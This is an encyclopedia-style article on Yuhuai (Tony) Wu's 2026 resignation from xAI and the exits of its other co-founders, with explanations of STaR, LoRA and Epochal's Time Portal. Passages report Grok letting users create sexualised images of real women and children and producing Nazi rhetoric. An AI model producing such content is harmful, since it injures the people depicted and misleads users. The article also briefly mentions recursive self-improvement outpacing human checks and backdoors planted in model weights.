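# Yuhuai (Tony) Wu's resignation from xAI and the departure of its co-founders

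## xAI, its twelve founders and Wu's role

xAI is the artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, founded with eleven other people in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot built on them, which xAI offers mainly through the social network X. Yuhuai (Tony) Wu was one of the eleven. He led xAI's reasoning team, the group that trained models to work through a problem in steps before answering, and he announced his resignation in February 2026. Jimmy Ba, another founder and once Wu's doctoral supervisor, followed within a day, and by the end of March Musk was the only founder left. The company has also changed owner and name. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and it became SpaceXAI on 6 July. In October Musk said he would rename it again, to SpaceXSI, but gave no date, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI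 will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*.

### Founding and mission

xAI grew out of a quarrel. Musk had helped to create OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and left its board in 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the next year and later took some $13 billion from Microsoft, and Musk came to describe it as "effectively controlled by Microsoft". In March 2023 he and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, incorporated a business called X.AI in Nevada, as Metz and McBride (2023) reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*. That same month Musk joined a public call for developers to pause the training of powerful AI models. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI board member, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing a six-month pause while speeding up his own effort.

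The company launched publicly on 12 July 2023. xAI (2023) gave its goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe" but did not say what product or research programme would serve it. It named one outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of existential dangers from AI. Most of the short announcement described the team's earlier work elsewhere, starting with the Adam optimizer, a widely used procedure for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. Ba had written the 2014 paper on Adam with Diederik Kingma, and by the launch other papers had cited it more than 95,000 times.

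### The founders and how reports count them

xAI named twelve men on its website, Musk among them, and a majority had worked at Google or at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Most of the previous employers below come from Beltran (2023), in *xAI org chart*, who drew heavily on LinkedIn profiles. Job titles at xAI were loose, and several founders called themselves simply members of the technical staff. Later reporting gives a better idea of what they did, chiefly Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). For the two founders who worked on Grok's coding and image products, the sources are Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) and a Chinese report, 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026).

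| Founder | Previous employer | Job at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX, which he still ran | Chief executive |
| Igor Babuschkin | Google DeepMind; had also worked at OpenAI | Chief engineer |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google and DeepMind | Led pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | Led the reasoning team |
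| Christian Szegedy | Google | AI researcher |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Led research and safety |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Founding member of the technical team |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Technical staff; later Musk's de facto chief of staff |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Oversaw infrastructure |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | Mathematician |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | Oversaw image generation; also linked to Grok's coding product |
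| Zihang Dai | Google | Technical staff; a leading figure in the coding and image products |

Reports differ on whether to count Musk among xAI's founders. Reuters' *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus* (2026) counted twelve founders, including Musk, so exactly half had left after Ba's exit. The Next Web excluded Musk and counted eleven, so the same six departures made up slightly more than half.

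Some reports call Wu the fourth founder to leave, and others the fifth. Counting from 2023, he was the fifth, after Kosic, Szegedy, Babuschkin and Yang. He was the fourth only if the count starts a year before his resignation, which excludes Kosic, who had moved to OpenAI in mid-2024. The two counts are easy to confuse. Nolan wrote that five of the first six exits fell within the past year, but then gave Kosic as an example and included his mid-2024 date. The five who left within that year were Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang, Wu and Ba.

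### Wu's path to xAI

Wu earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Roger Grosse and Jimmy Ba. He then did postdoctoral research at Stanford with Percy Liang and Jay McClelland, and worked at Google in the N2Formal group under Christian Szegedy. The two positions overlapped, since he gave both affiliations on a March 2022 paper. On his Toronto web page, Wu described his main interest as "building machines that can reason". He had chosen to start with mathematics, aiming to build "an automated mathematician". Mathematics suits this work because a program can often check whether an answer or a formal proof is right.

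Wu had worked with several of his co-founders before xAI. Ba had been his supervisor and Szegedy his team leader, and the three had co-written a 2021 paper on teaching models the basic steps of mathematical reasoning. He had also been a co-author with Guodong Zhang, and with Babuschkin on the paper about AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Wu had worked on four of the achievements that xAI advertised at its launch, including AlphaStar and autoformalization, which means using a language model to translate ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language that a computer can check.

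Another of the four was Minerva, a language model that solved 51% of the problems in the MATH benchmark in June 2022. Wu later listed it beside AlphaGeometry, a system for olympiad geometry problems that he and four co-authors described in *Nature* in 2024. Both are now part of the field's history, and 51% on MATH would be unimpressive today. A simpler method best explains what he went on to do at xAI.

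### STaR: learning from one's own correct answers

By early 2022 researchers knew that language models did better on hard questions if they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Teaching a model to do this well seemed to require a large collection of worked solutions, which people would have to write by hand at great expense. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, proposed to let the model produce the collection itself. The name stands for "Self-Taught Reasoner", and the procedure is a loop:

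1. Show the model a handful of questions with worked reasoning (ten, for one of the tests), then give it thousands of questions for which only the final answers are known.
2. Have it write out its reasoning and an answer to each one.
3. Keep the attempts whose final answer is correct and throw away the rest.
4. Train the original model on the attempts that survived.
5. Go back to the second step with the improved model, and stop when the scores no longer rise.

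One of the paper's sample questions asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. If the model reasons that grapes are fruit and people keep fruit in baskets, and so answers "fruit basket", the attempt is discarded because the correct answer is "grocery cart". If it reasons instead that shoppers carry their goods to the till in a cart, and answers "grocery cart", both the reasoning and the answer become training data. The program checks only the final answer against the answer key, and no person reads or grades the reasoning.

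In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so it stalls once it has learned all it can from the easier ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model a second try with the correct answer as a hint. If it is told that the answer is the grocery cart, the model can much more easily write a justification for that answer. The researchers then deleted the hint and trained the model on the result as if it had got there unaided.

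The same point shows up in the mathematics. STaR approximates a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which training makes behaviour that earned a reward more likely. The direction in which training pushes the model is roughly

$$\nabla J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i=y_i)\,\nabla\log p_M(\hat{y}_i,\hat{r}_i\mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $\hat{r}_i$ is the reasoning the model wrote, $\hat{y}_i$ is its answer, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $p_M$ is the probability that the model gives to that reasoning and answer. The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i=y_i)$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they do not, so a wrong attempt is multiplied by zero and contributes nothing.

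Zelikman and colleagues tried this on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when it was given a few worked examples and 60.0% after training to answer directly. STaR raised its score to 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them. GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, had reached 73.0% after direct training. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-J's score with STaR was still low at 10.7%, compared with 5.8% after direct training, and the hints hardly helped.

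A correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, though. When a model adds two long numbers, a mistake in one step nearly always makes the total wrong, so checking the total is a decent check on the steps. But on a question with five options, blind guessing is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning is accepted. Zelikman and colleagues found cases where the model only asserted that the question implied its answer. The method also needs a model that can already reason a little. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

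*Generative Reward Models* (2024) cites four later works that adopted the procedure, and *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) builds on it to train models on broader reasoning strategies.

### What Wu led at xAI

Wu joined xAI at its founding in 2023. *杭州95后小伙，5亿买走硅谷城堡* (鹭羽, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes him as the central figure of the reasoning team by the launch of Grok 3 in 2025, where he appeared alongside Musk. xAI promoted Grok 3 as a model that thinks before it answers. 鹭羽 treats that feature, along with the model's ability to backtrack and check its own work, as applications of Wu's earlier research. The similarity is clear, but 鹭羽 gives no technical account of how xAI trained Grok 3, so the article does not establish that Grok 3 used STaR.

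His standing rose after that launch. In an organisation chart last updated in November 2025, The Information named Wu and Guodong Zhang as two of the most important figures at xAI and noted that Musk had promoted both that year. Nolan and The Next Web report that Wu led the reasoning team. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) reports that he led work on both the company's foundation models (the large general-purpose models underneath its products) and their reasoning, and that he reported directly to Musk. His promotion may explain the difference. By either account, he was running work central to Grok when he left, which was not true of every founder who left before him.

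### From separate start-up to part of SpaceX

In July 2023 xAI described itself as separate from X Corp, the owner of X, but said it would work closely with that company. In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, and Musk said the two companies' futures were "intertwined", as Fortune (2026) recounted. When X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, left in July 2025, nobody replaced her, and three executives divided up her responsibilities.

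On 2 February 2026, SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI, again entirely in stock. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Weeks earlier, Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI at a valuation of about $230 billion. Musk ran all three companies, so no independent buyer had agreed to the $250 billion price.

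Musk presented the purchase as a step towards satellite data centres that would run AI models in space. Nolan reported that sceptics saw it as a way for SpaceX to help supply the enormous sums xAI needed for chips and electricity. The Decoder wrote that xAI generated almost no revenue of its own, while its models cost billions to develop and run. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly as early as June. Wu announced his resignation about a week after the deal.

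## The resignations of Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba in February 2026

Wu posted his farewell on X late on Monday 9 February, a week after SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI. Ba posted his on Tuesday afternoon. Neither gave a reason for leaving. Most of the public evidence about their exits comes from those short posts and a few press reports about pressure inside the company, chiefly one in the Financial Times.

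### Monday night to Wednesday

Reports disagree about which day Wu resigned, mainly because of time zones. Orland (2026), in *Grok-maker xAI loses another co-founder*, put the announcement late on Monday, while the Memphis Flyer put it early on Tuesday. Memphis is two hours ahead of California, so both are right if Wu posted between 10 p.m. and midnight Pacific time.

The time of Ba's post is less certain. LatestLY (2026), an Indian news site, gives Tuesday afternoon and the Memphis Flyer gives Tuesday evening, which together suggest that he posted between three and six o'clock in the afternoon in California, fifteen to twenty hours after Wu. LatestLY's copy of the post is dated Wednesday 11 February, but that day had already begun in India.

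Bueno Rebolledo and Thomas (2026) covered both exits for Reuters in *Two co-founders of Elon Musk’s xAI resign, joining exodus*, timestamped 8:26 pm on Tuesday, and cited the Financial Times on the background to Ba's. On Wednesday Musk told staff that he had reorganised the company, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). That article was timestamped 2:33 pm California time, less than two days after Wu's post.

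### What Wu wrote

Wu opened his post with "I resigned from xAI today", which presented the exit as his own decision. The rest is warm and mostly about the people he was leaving.

Wu wrote that the company "and the family we became" would stay with him forever, and that he would miss "the people, the warrooms, and all those battles we have fought together". In a software company, a war room is where a team gathers to work on something urgent, such as a launch or a failure, until it is finished. The line gives some idea of the pace at xAI, but it isn't evidence of a quarrel, since Wu meant battles that he and his colleagues had fought on the same side.

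Wu said it was time for his "next chapter", in an era when "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains and redefine what's possible". He also thanked Musk for "believing in the mission", which he did not define, and for "the ride of a lifetime", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Can’t Stop Bleeding Cofounders*.

The sentence about small teams has been interpreted more than any other. Orland suggested that it could hint at why Wu left, and pointed out that xAI reportedly had 1,200 employees as of March 2025. On this reading, Wu no longer thought a large company was the best place for his work and meant to start a small one. That is possible, and founders of AI companies often leave to start another, but it is an inference from one sentence, and people who were staying at xAI talked in much the same way. Gizmodo quoted Ethan He, an xAI engineer who was recruiting at the time, describing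 the company as a "small focused team" that moved quickly. Macrohard, xAI's project to build AI agents that could do the work of a whole company, was based on the same belief that a few people with good AI could replace a large organisation. Wu could have written the sentence at any time in his last year at xAI, and it would also suit someone going to a university or to a small group inside a bigger laboratory.

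Wu gave no reason for leaving, named no next employer and made no complaint. He did not mention safety either, although xAI was then facing a scandal because Grok had let users make sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked access to Grok, and British regulators had opened an investigation. But The Decoder judged that Wu's departure "likely has nothing to do with the controversies", citing his friendly words to Musk.

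The guess may well be right, but the thanks in Wu's farewell post are weak evidence for it. People who leave a job unhappily often thank their employer in public, especially in a small field. Wu's job is somewhat better evidence. He ran the work on reasoning, while Guodong Zhang oversaw image generation, so the scandal did not arise in the part of xAI that Wu managed. Still, a founder can object to what happens in another department. Wu did not say in the post whether he did, so the claim that he resigned in protest over safety needs other evidence.

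### Ba's job and his post

Ba had a broader job than Wu. Besides research and safety, he oversaw products for businesses, according to Arbiterz's *Sixth xAI Co-Founder Exits Company Following Internal Tensions*. He reported directly to Musk, as Wu did, according to LatestLY. Techzine credits him with an important contribution to the Grok 4 models. Before xAI, he was an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where he had studied under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Because Ba's job included safety, his farewell is a more natural place than Wu's to look for a warning.

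He began with "Last day at xAI", and went on to describe the company's mission as pushing humanity up "the Kardashev tech tree". The phrase joins two ideas. A tech tree, in strategy games, is a chart of inventions in which each one unlocks the next. The Kardashev scale comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 proposed ranking civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilisation commands roughly the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

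$$K=\frac{\log_{10}P-6}{10}$$

Here $P$ is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Humanity uses around $2\times10^{13}$ watts, for a score of about 0.73. Each further tenth of a point requires ten times as much power, so reaching Type I, at $10^{16}$ watts, would take about 500 times what people use now. This differs from the ambition xAI announced in 2023, "to understand the true nature of the universe", but it fits a new owner that builds rockets and wants to put data centres in orbit.

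Ba wrote that he was grateful to have helped found the company. He thanked Musk for bringing the team together, and said he was proud of its work and would "continue to stay close as a friend of the team".

Ba followed his thanks with forecasts, writing, "We are heading to an age of 100x productivity with the right tools". He did not say whose productivity he meant, or compared with what. Taken literally, a hundredfold gain would let twelve people do the work of the 1,200 whom xAI reportedly employed in March 2025. Wu had made a similar point about small teams the night before.

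He then made a bolder prediction, that recursive self-improvement loops would "likely go live" within twelve months. In these loops, AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build the next. A model might write training code, choose and run experiments, and produce the data from which its successor learns. If the successor is better at those jobs, the next round can go faster. STaR, the method Wu helped devise in 2022, contains a small version of the idea, since the model trains on reasoning it wrote itself. But people designed that loop and supplied the correct answers, and the model could not change the procedure when its scores stopped rising. In the loops that worry many AI-safety researchers, the systems would improve the procedure too, perhaps faster than people could check the results.

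Ba's prediction is ambiguous. "Go live" could mean that AI would do a large share of the research while people still chose the direction, or that the loop would run with hardly any people involved. The first is much more likely than the second. He also did not say which company would achieve it. His twelve months end in February 2027.

Ba came closest to explaining his departure when he said it was "time to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a machine-learning joke meaning that he wanted to step back and work out again where he should be heading. The gradient measures how a model's error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and training uses it to adjust the parameters in the direction that should reduce the error. Adam, the method Ba helped devise, rescales those adjustments for each parameter. Ba did not say whether he had come to doubt xAI's direction or only his own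 place in it.

Ba closed by predicting that 2026 would be "insane" and probably the busiest and "most consequential" year for the future of the species. The wording is neutral, since a year can be consequential because it goes well, though a reader who knows that Ba ran safety may hear alarm in it. He named no danger, asked for no precaution, and did not criticise how xAI handled either. His silence about the risks is striking because he thought AI was about to begin improving itself and had just given up responsibility for xAI's safety work, but it is as consistent with optimism as with worry he chose not to voice.

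### How the two farewells differ

In their posts, both men thanked Musk warmly and said they expected AI to multiply what a few people could do. Neither mentioned the other, though they had worked together for years. The posts give no evidence that they had agreed to leave together or that one resignation prompted the other, although the timing might suggest it.

The two announcements describe the exit differently. Wu wrote that he had resigned and mentioned a next chapter, so he seems to have had a plan, even if only to rest. Ba announced his last day, which leaves open who had decided on it, and wrote of rethinking. Reporters generally described both departures as resignations. Ba offered to stay close to the team, while Wu wrote as if he expected to miss it. Only Ba attached a date to his forecast, so his is the one that events can prove wrong.

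### The reports of pressure from Musk

The Financial Times gave the most specific account of why Ba left. According to Bueno Rebolledo and Thomas, the newspaper reported that his resignation followed tensions within xAI's technical team over demands to improve the performance of its models, as Musk pushed to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Ba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked him about the report.

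Nolan described tensions over technical demands and the pace of product development as Macrohard competed with established tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. According to the Financial Times, Musk was also frustrated with xAI's "companions", chatbot characters meant for ongoing personal conversation, because people were using them less than the company had expected.

This is better evidence about Ba than anything in his own post, because it concerns a particular dispute in a team he helped to lead. It does not establish why he resigned, since he could have left after the dispute for other reasons. In relaying the report, Reuters did not say which side Ba took or whether Musk wanted him gone. If the account is right, Ba was under pressure to make the models better and faster. Whether that pressure limited the safety work he also ran is a separate question, on which former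 employees later made claims.

Reuters linked the Financial Times account only to Ba. Wu faced the same demands, since his work was central to Grok. But Musk had promoted him in 2025, and Wayt (2025), in *xAI*, still listed him among the company's most important figures in late November, eleven weeks before he left. He may have fallen out of favour quickly, or he may have left while Musk still wanted him.

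Wayt leaned towards the first. Writing in The Information the week of the exits, he argued that when Musk concentrates on a problem, he tends either to fire people or to make them so miserable that they quit, and that this seemed to have happened again. He had reported the week before that Musk was dissatisfied with progress on Grok, so he expected more senior people to leave xAI in the coming weeks. The five remaining founders other than Musk had all left by the end of March. This correct forecast lends some support to his account of the company, but his explanation of Wu's exit is still an inference from a pattern, with no named witness or document about Wu's case.

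### Since February

As of mid-August 2026, Wu had no publicly known new job or company. Six months without one is only weak evidence against the idea that he left with a start-up ready to launch, since AI start-ups often work in private until they have raised money or have something to show. Ba had been even less definite about his plans. He wrote in his post that he would remain a friend of the xAI team and spend some time rethinking, but did not indicate whether he would return to university research or join another company.

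In November 2026, three of their former colleagues, Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss, launched Epochal (Constantin, 2026, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*). It is a small company of the sort that reporters imagined for Wu.

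## The nine other founders: when they left, what they said and what they did next

Besides Wu and Ba, nine founders left xAI between April 2024 and March 2026, four before Wu and five after Ba. Most said little about why. Of the nine, Igor Babuschkin wrote the fullest farewell and most clearly tied his plans to AI safety.

### Kyle Kosic, April 2024

Kosic left xAI in April 2024, nine months after its public launch, and returned to OpenAI, his previous employer. The news came out only at the end of June, when Mathews (2024) reported the April date from Kosic's LinkedIn profile in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left*. That delay may be why some later accounts put his exit in mid-2024.

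OpenAI confirmed that it had rehired Kosic. Neither he nor xAI answered Mathews's questions, so his reasons for leaving are unknown. In a slide deck given to prospective investors, xAI featured him prominently as a founding member and described his work as automation and distributed computing, which means spreading one job across many machines. About a month after he left, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion.

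### Christian Szegedy, February 2025

Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) and The Next Web date Szegedy's exit to February 2025, though some outlets give 2024. He became chief scientist of Morph Labs, an AI start-up, and then founded Math Inc, which he spun out of Morph, according to the programme notes for the podcast episode *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk*.

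He left xAI to work on formal mathematics, the hosts said in The Information Bottleneck's podcast episode *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026). He was returning to the field, having led the Google group in which Wu worked on autoformalization.

Szegedy thinks this work can also make AI safer, as he argued in TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025). Language models normally reason in prose, where a plausible sentence can hide a mistake or a deception. If a model writes its reasoning in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a checker tests every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the model. The checker's results can also help train better models, much as the answer key does in STaR, except that Lean checks the steps as well as the result.

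Math Inc's system, Gauss, has provided some evidence that this is practical. In two weeks it wrote a formal proof of the strong prime number theorem. The theorem limits how far the count of primes up to a given number can differ from a standard estimate. According to The Information Bottleneck, human experts had expected the proof to take another year.

The weak point is autoformalization, the translation from prose into code. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what anyone meant. An AI told Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, that his proof had passed, but the proof established something other than what he wanted, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) recounted in *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判*. A mathematician can catch such a mismatch by reading a short theorem, but it is much harder to see how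 anyone would write "this AI system is safe" as a formal statement.

Szegedy's forecasts have been fairly close. In 2019 he aimed for a superhuman AI mathematician by 2029, and in 2024 he moved the date to 2026. He also offered to bet on June 2026 in a discussion with François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the roughly 80-year-old unit distance conjecture. Most of the other results that 新智元 lists in his support came between July and September, including Anthropic's complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. Whether he was right by June depends on what counts as superhuman.

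### Igor Babuschkin, August 2025

Babuschkin, the chief engineer, announced on X on 13 August 2025 that he had just finished his last day. He had been responsible for engineering, infrastructure and applied AI projects. In his letter he said that he had built many of the early tools for training Grok and that the team had assembled a supercomputer in Memphis in 120 days.

Babuschkin had only praise for xAI. He recalled that when he first met Musk they "talked for hours about AI and what the future might hold", and that both saw a need for a new company with a different kind of mission. Musk thanked him publicly, replying, "We wouldn't be here without you", according to SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025).

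Babuschkin traced his decision to a dinner with Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Tegmark was a leading advocate of the 2023 call for a pause in AI training, which Musk also supported. He showed Babuschkin a photograph of his two young sons and asked how to build AI so that children like them would grow up safely and flourish. Babuschkin wrote that the conversation affected him deeply.

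He then announced a venture capital firm, Babuschkin Ventures, which would support AI-safety research and invest in start-ups whose systems "advance humanity and unlock the mysteries of our universe". The second purpose is close to xAI's own mission, so the firm's stated aims went beyond safety. He was optimistic about the future in the letter, writing, "The singularity is near, but humanity's future is bright!"

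Babuschkin said he was leaving to work on safety, but did not say he was leaving because xAI was unsafe. In July, Grok had produced Nazi rhetoric, and a newer feature let users make nude videos of public figures. The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift* noted that he did not connect his exit with these scandals, but suggested from the timing that ethical concerns may have played a part. Six months later, the same outlet drew the opposite conclusion from Wu's farewell, though it was no friendlier than Babuschkin's. The suspicion about Babuschkin is still a guess, but his decision to work on safety next makes it more reasonable than it would be for Wu.

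### River AI

Babuschkin incorporated another AI company, River AI, in Nevada on 20 April 2026 and launched it in June with a group of former xAI and Tesla employees. On 11 August, River announced that it had raised $1.1 billion. The investment firms General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the round, and the other investors included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture arm of its rival AMD, and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, according to The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn*. River did not disclose its valuation, but Forbes had reported in May that Babuschkin was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $5 billion and planned to invest up to $100 million himself.

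River works with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter because their developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training. Most companies now rent access to a closed model from a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pay by the amount of text it processes. River's first product instead lets a company train an open-weight model on its own data and keep the result, while River runs the machines.

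To make this affordable, River uses a method called LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices, and retraining all of them takes a great deal of computing power. LoRA leaves an original matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + UV$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If $U$ is 4,096 by 16 and $V$ is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training changes only $U$ and $V$, so a provider can keep one copy of the large model and store a small correction for each customer.

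Babuschkin says that with a coding agent he can set up a complex reinforcement-learning run on River in 15 to 20 minutes. His larger ambition is to give individuals the same control. For example, a user could tell the model to be less formal, and its weights would change to make it permanently less formal. One method River is exploring for this is self-distillation. Roughly, the model answers with the request in its prompt, and is then trained to answer the same way without it. Babuschkin concedes that this isn't really possible yet for ordinary users, and the current product needs a lot of data and someone who can code.

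His stated aim no longer includes safety. In General Catalyst's *Own Your AI Experience* (2026), an interview with the chief executive of River's lead investor, he talked about ownership, cost and control. The one security concern he raised was that someone could plant hidden behaviour in a model's weights, and he used it to argue that the United States needs better open models than China's. He did not mention Tegmark or safety research. The interview was promotional, so that omission alone would prove little, but The Star's *His startup’s goal* (2026) gives the same aim, AI that "anyone can control and shape" for their own needs. The Next Web mentions the venture firm only as his initial plan on leaving xAI.

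His stated motive has also changed. In 2025 he credited a conversation about children and safe AI. In 2026 he told General Catalyst that his work on Grok had made him realise that a few big companies would own and control a technology that was going to change the world. "It can't be one large company that controls everything," he said.

That is arguably a safety concern too, since a company with sole control of very powerful AI could do great harm even if the AI always obeyed it. But open weights are also dangerous, because a developer cannot take back a published model, and a user who can fine-tune it can often train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. River's business is to make fine-tuning easy, and Babuschkin did not address this problem in the interview. He also said he could imagine the most capable systems staying closed, with access only for governments and large corporations,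 while everyone else used open models. If that happens, River will have spread control only over less capable AI, and the concentration he objects to will remain for the most capable systems.

### The departures of 2026

Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of complications from chronic Lyme disease, as Orland reported.

After Wu and Ba resigned in February, the five founders who remained with Musk all left within seven weeks. Toby Pohlen left in late February, weeks after taking over Macrohard, an AI-agent project that xAI later paused. People planning to leave don't usually accept a big new job, so something may have changed for him in those weeks.

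Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang left in March. Zhang, who oversaw image generation, announced his exit on 12 March, the same day Musk said he was rebuilding the company, according to Bloomberg. By mid-March, only Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen remained.

Kroiss told people in March that he was leaving. According to Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*, he had led pretraining and also worked on improving xAI's coding models. Nordeen, the last to go, left on Friday 27 March. He had managed technical programmes for Tesla's self-driving team before joining xAI, where he ran operations for Musk and reported directly to him. His exit became visible when the xAI badge disappeared from his X profile. Neither Asia Business Daily nor The Next Web quoted Kroiss or Nordeen on his reasons.

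Pohlen and Nordeen are also missing from a short list of start-ups by former xAI staff in InternetUA's *ШІ зазирне у минуле інтернету, щоб передбачати майбутнє* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Bloomberg. The other three of the final five have gone into business together.

### Epochal

Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched Epochal on 24 November 2026. They want to build an advanced model that helps people make decisions, and they believe that better-than-human forecasting could change almost every industry. The team includes former employees of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to InternetUA.

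Zhang invested $100 million of his own money in Epochal, according to Constantin, who cited Bloomberg. The company has not named any other investors, and its representative declined to comment on funding.

Forecasters improve by making predictions and checking the outcomes, but waiting for real events is slow. A model could instead practice on millions of questions about past events, whose answers are already known, but if it has access to today's web, it can look them up. Epochal's first product, Time Portal, is meant to prevent that. It gives an AI agent an archive of more than a trillion pages and shows it the web as it was at a chosen moment in the past 30 years, down to the minute for busy sites. The agent works inside a simulated computer whose clock, software and downloads all match that date, to keep the agent from discovering the real one.

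A developer could then set the date to a week before an old election, let the agent research the race and ask for the probability that a candidate would win. One common way to grade the answers is the Brier score:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the agent gave, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An agent that gave the winner a 70% chance would score 0.09 on that question, and one that gave it 50% would score 0.25. Training can then reward the habits that lead to low scores. This is similar to STaR, with the outcomes of past events used as the correct answers.

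Epochal tested the portal on 347 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, two sites where people bet on future events. Its agents first made forecasts on the live web. Some weeks later, Epochal sent agents back through Time Portal to forecast the same questions, and the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is good evidence that the portal reproduces the recent web without leaking outcomes, because leaks would have pulled the second set towards the right answers. But it isn't evidence that the forecasts were accurate, since two sets of bad forecasts can match just as closely. It is also little evidence of how complete the archive is for a year like 1999.

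Another problem is that a model that read about an election in pretraining may remember the winner, whatever date the simulated computer shows. No archive can solve this, because a fair practice run would need a model trained only on text from before the election. Epochal also has not explained how it collected its trillion pages or whether it has licences for them.

### xAI after its founders

Besides the founders, more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok had left since SpaceX bought xAI in February, The Information reported. Some resigned, and the company fired or laid off others. Meta and the AI start-up Thinking Machines were among the companies hiring them.

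Fifty departures is a lot for a laboratory of this kind. Orland pointed out that 900 of the 1,200 people xAI reportedly employed in March 2025 were "AI tutors", who helped train Grok. Fifty would have been a sixth of the remaining 300 or so, though the company may have grown before the exits began. Eric Zelikman, who led the work on STaR and had close ties to Wu's research, had left xAI earlier and has since helped set up a research laboratory called Humans&.

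Despite the founders' exits, SpaceX was preparing at the end of March to go public in the middle of 2026, in a listing that could value it at $1.75 trillion, according to The Next Web. That would be 40% more than the combined value of SpaceX and xAI when they merged. Tesla shareholders sued Musk over the $2 billion that Tesla had put into xAI in January, arguing that he had in effect steered their money into his own private venture.

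xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, and Musk's second new name, SpaceXSI, seems to be coming into use as well. In The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*, the unit is the "SpaceX Super Intelligence group". It had just laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and video, and they were most of the team. Image generation had been Zhang's responsibility until March.

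Grok was still behind in late 2026, when the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By then, Musk had made a deal with Anthropic, one of the rivals he had been pushing his researchers to catch. Platformer's *Did xAI just concede the AI race?* acknowledged that he had many reasons for the deal, but argued that he would not have made it if he were ahead.

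## Explanations for the departures and the evidence for each

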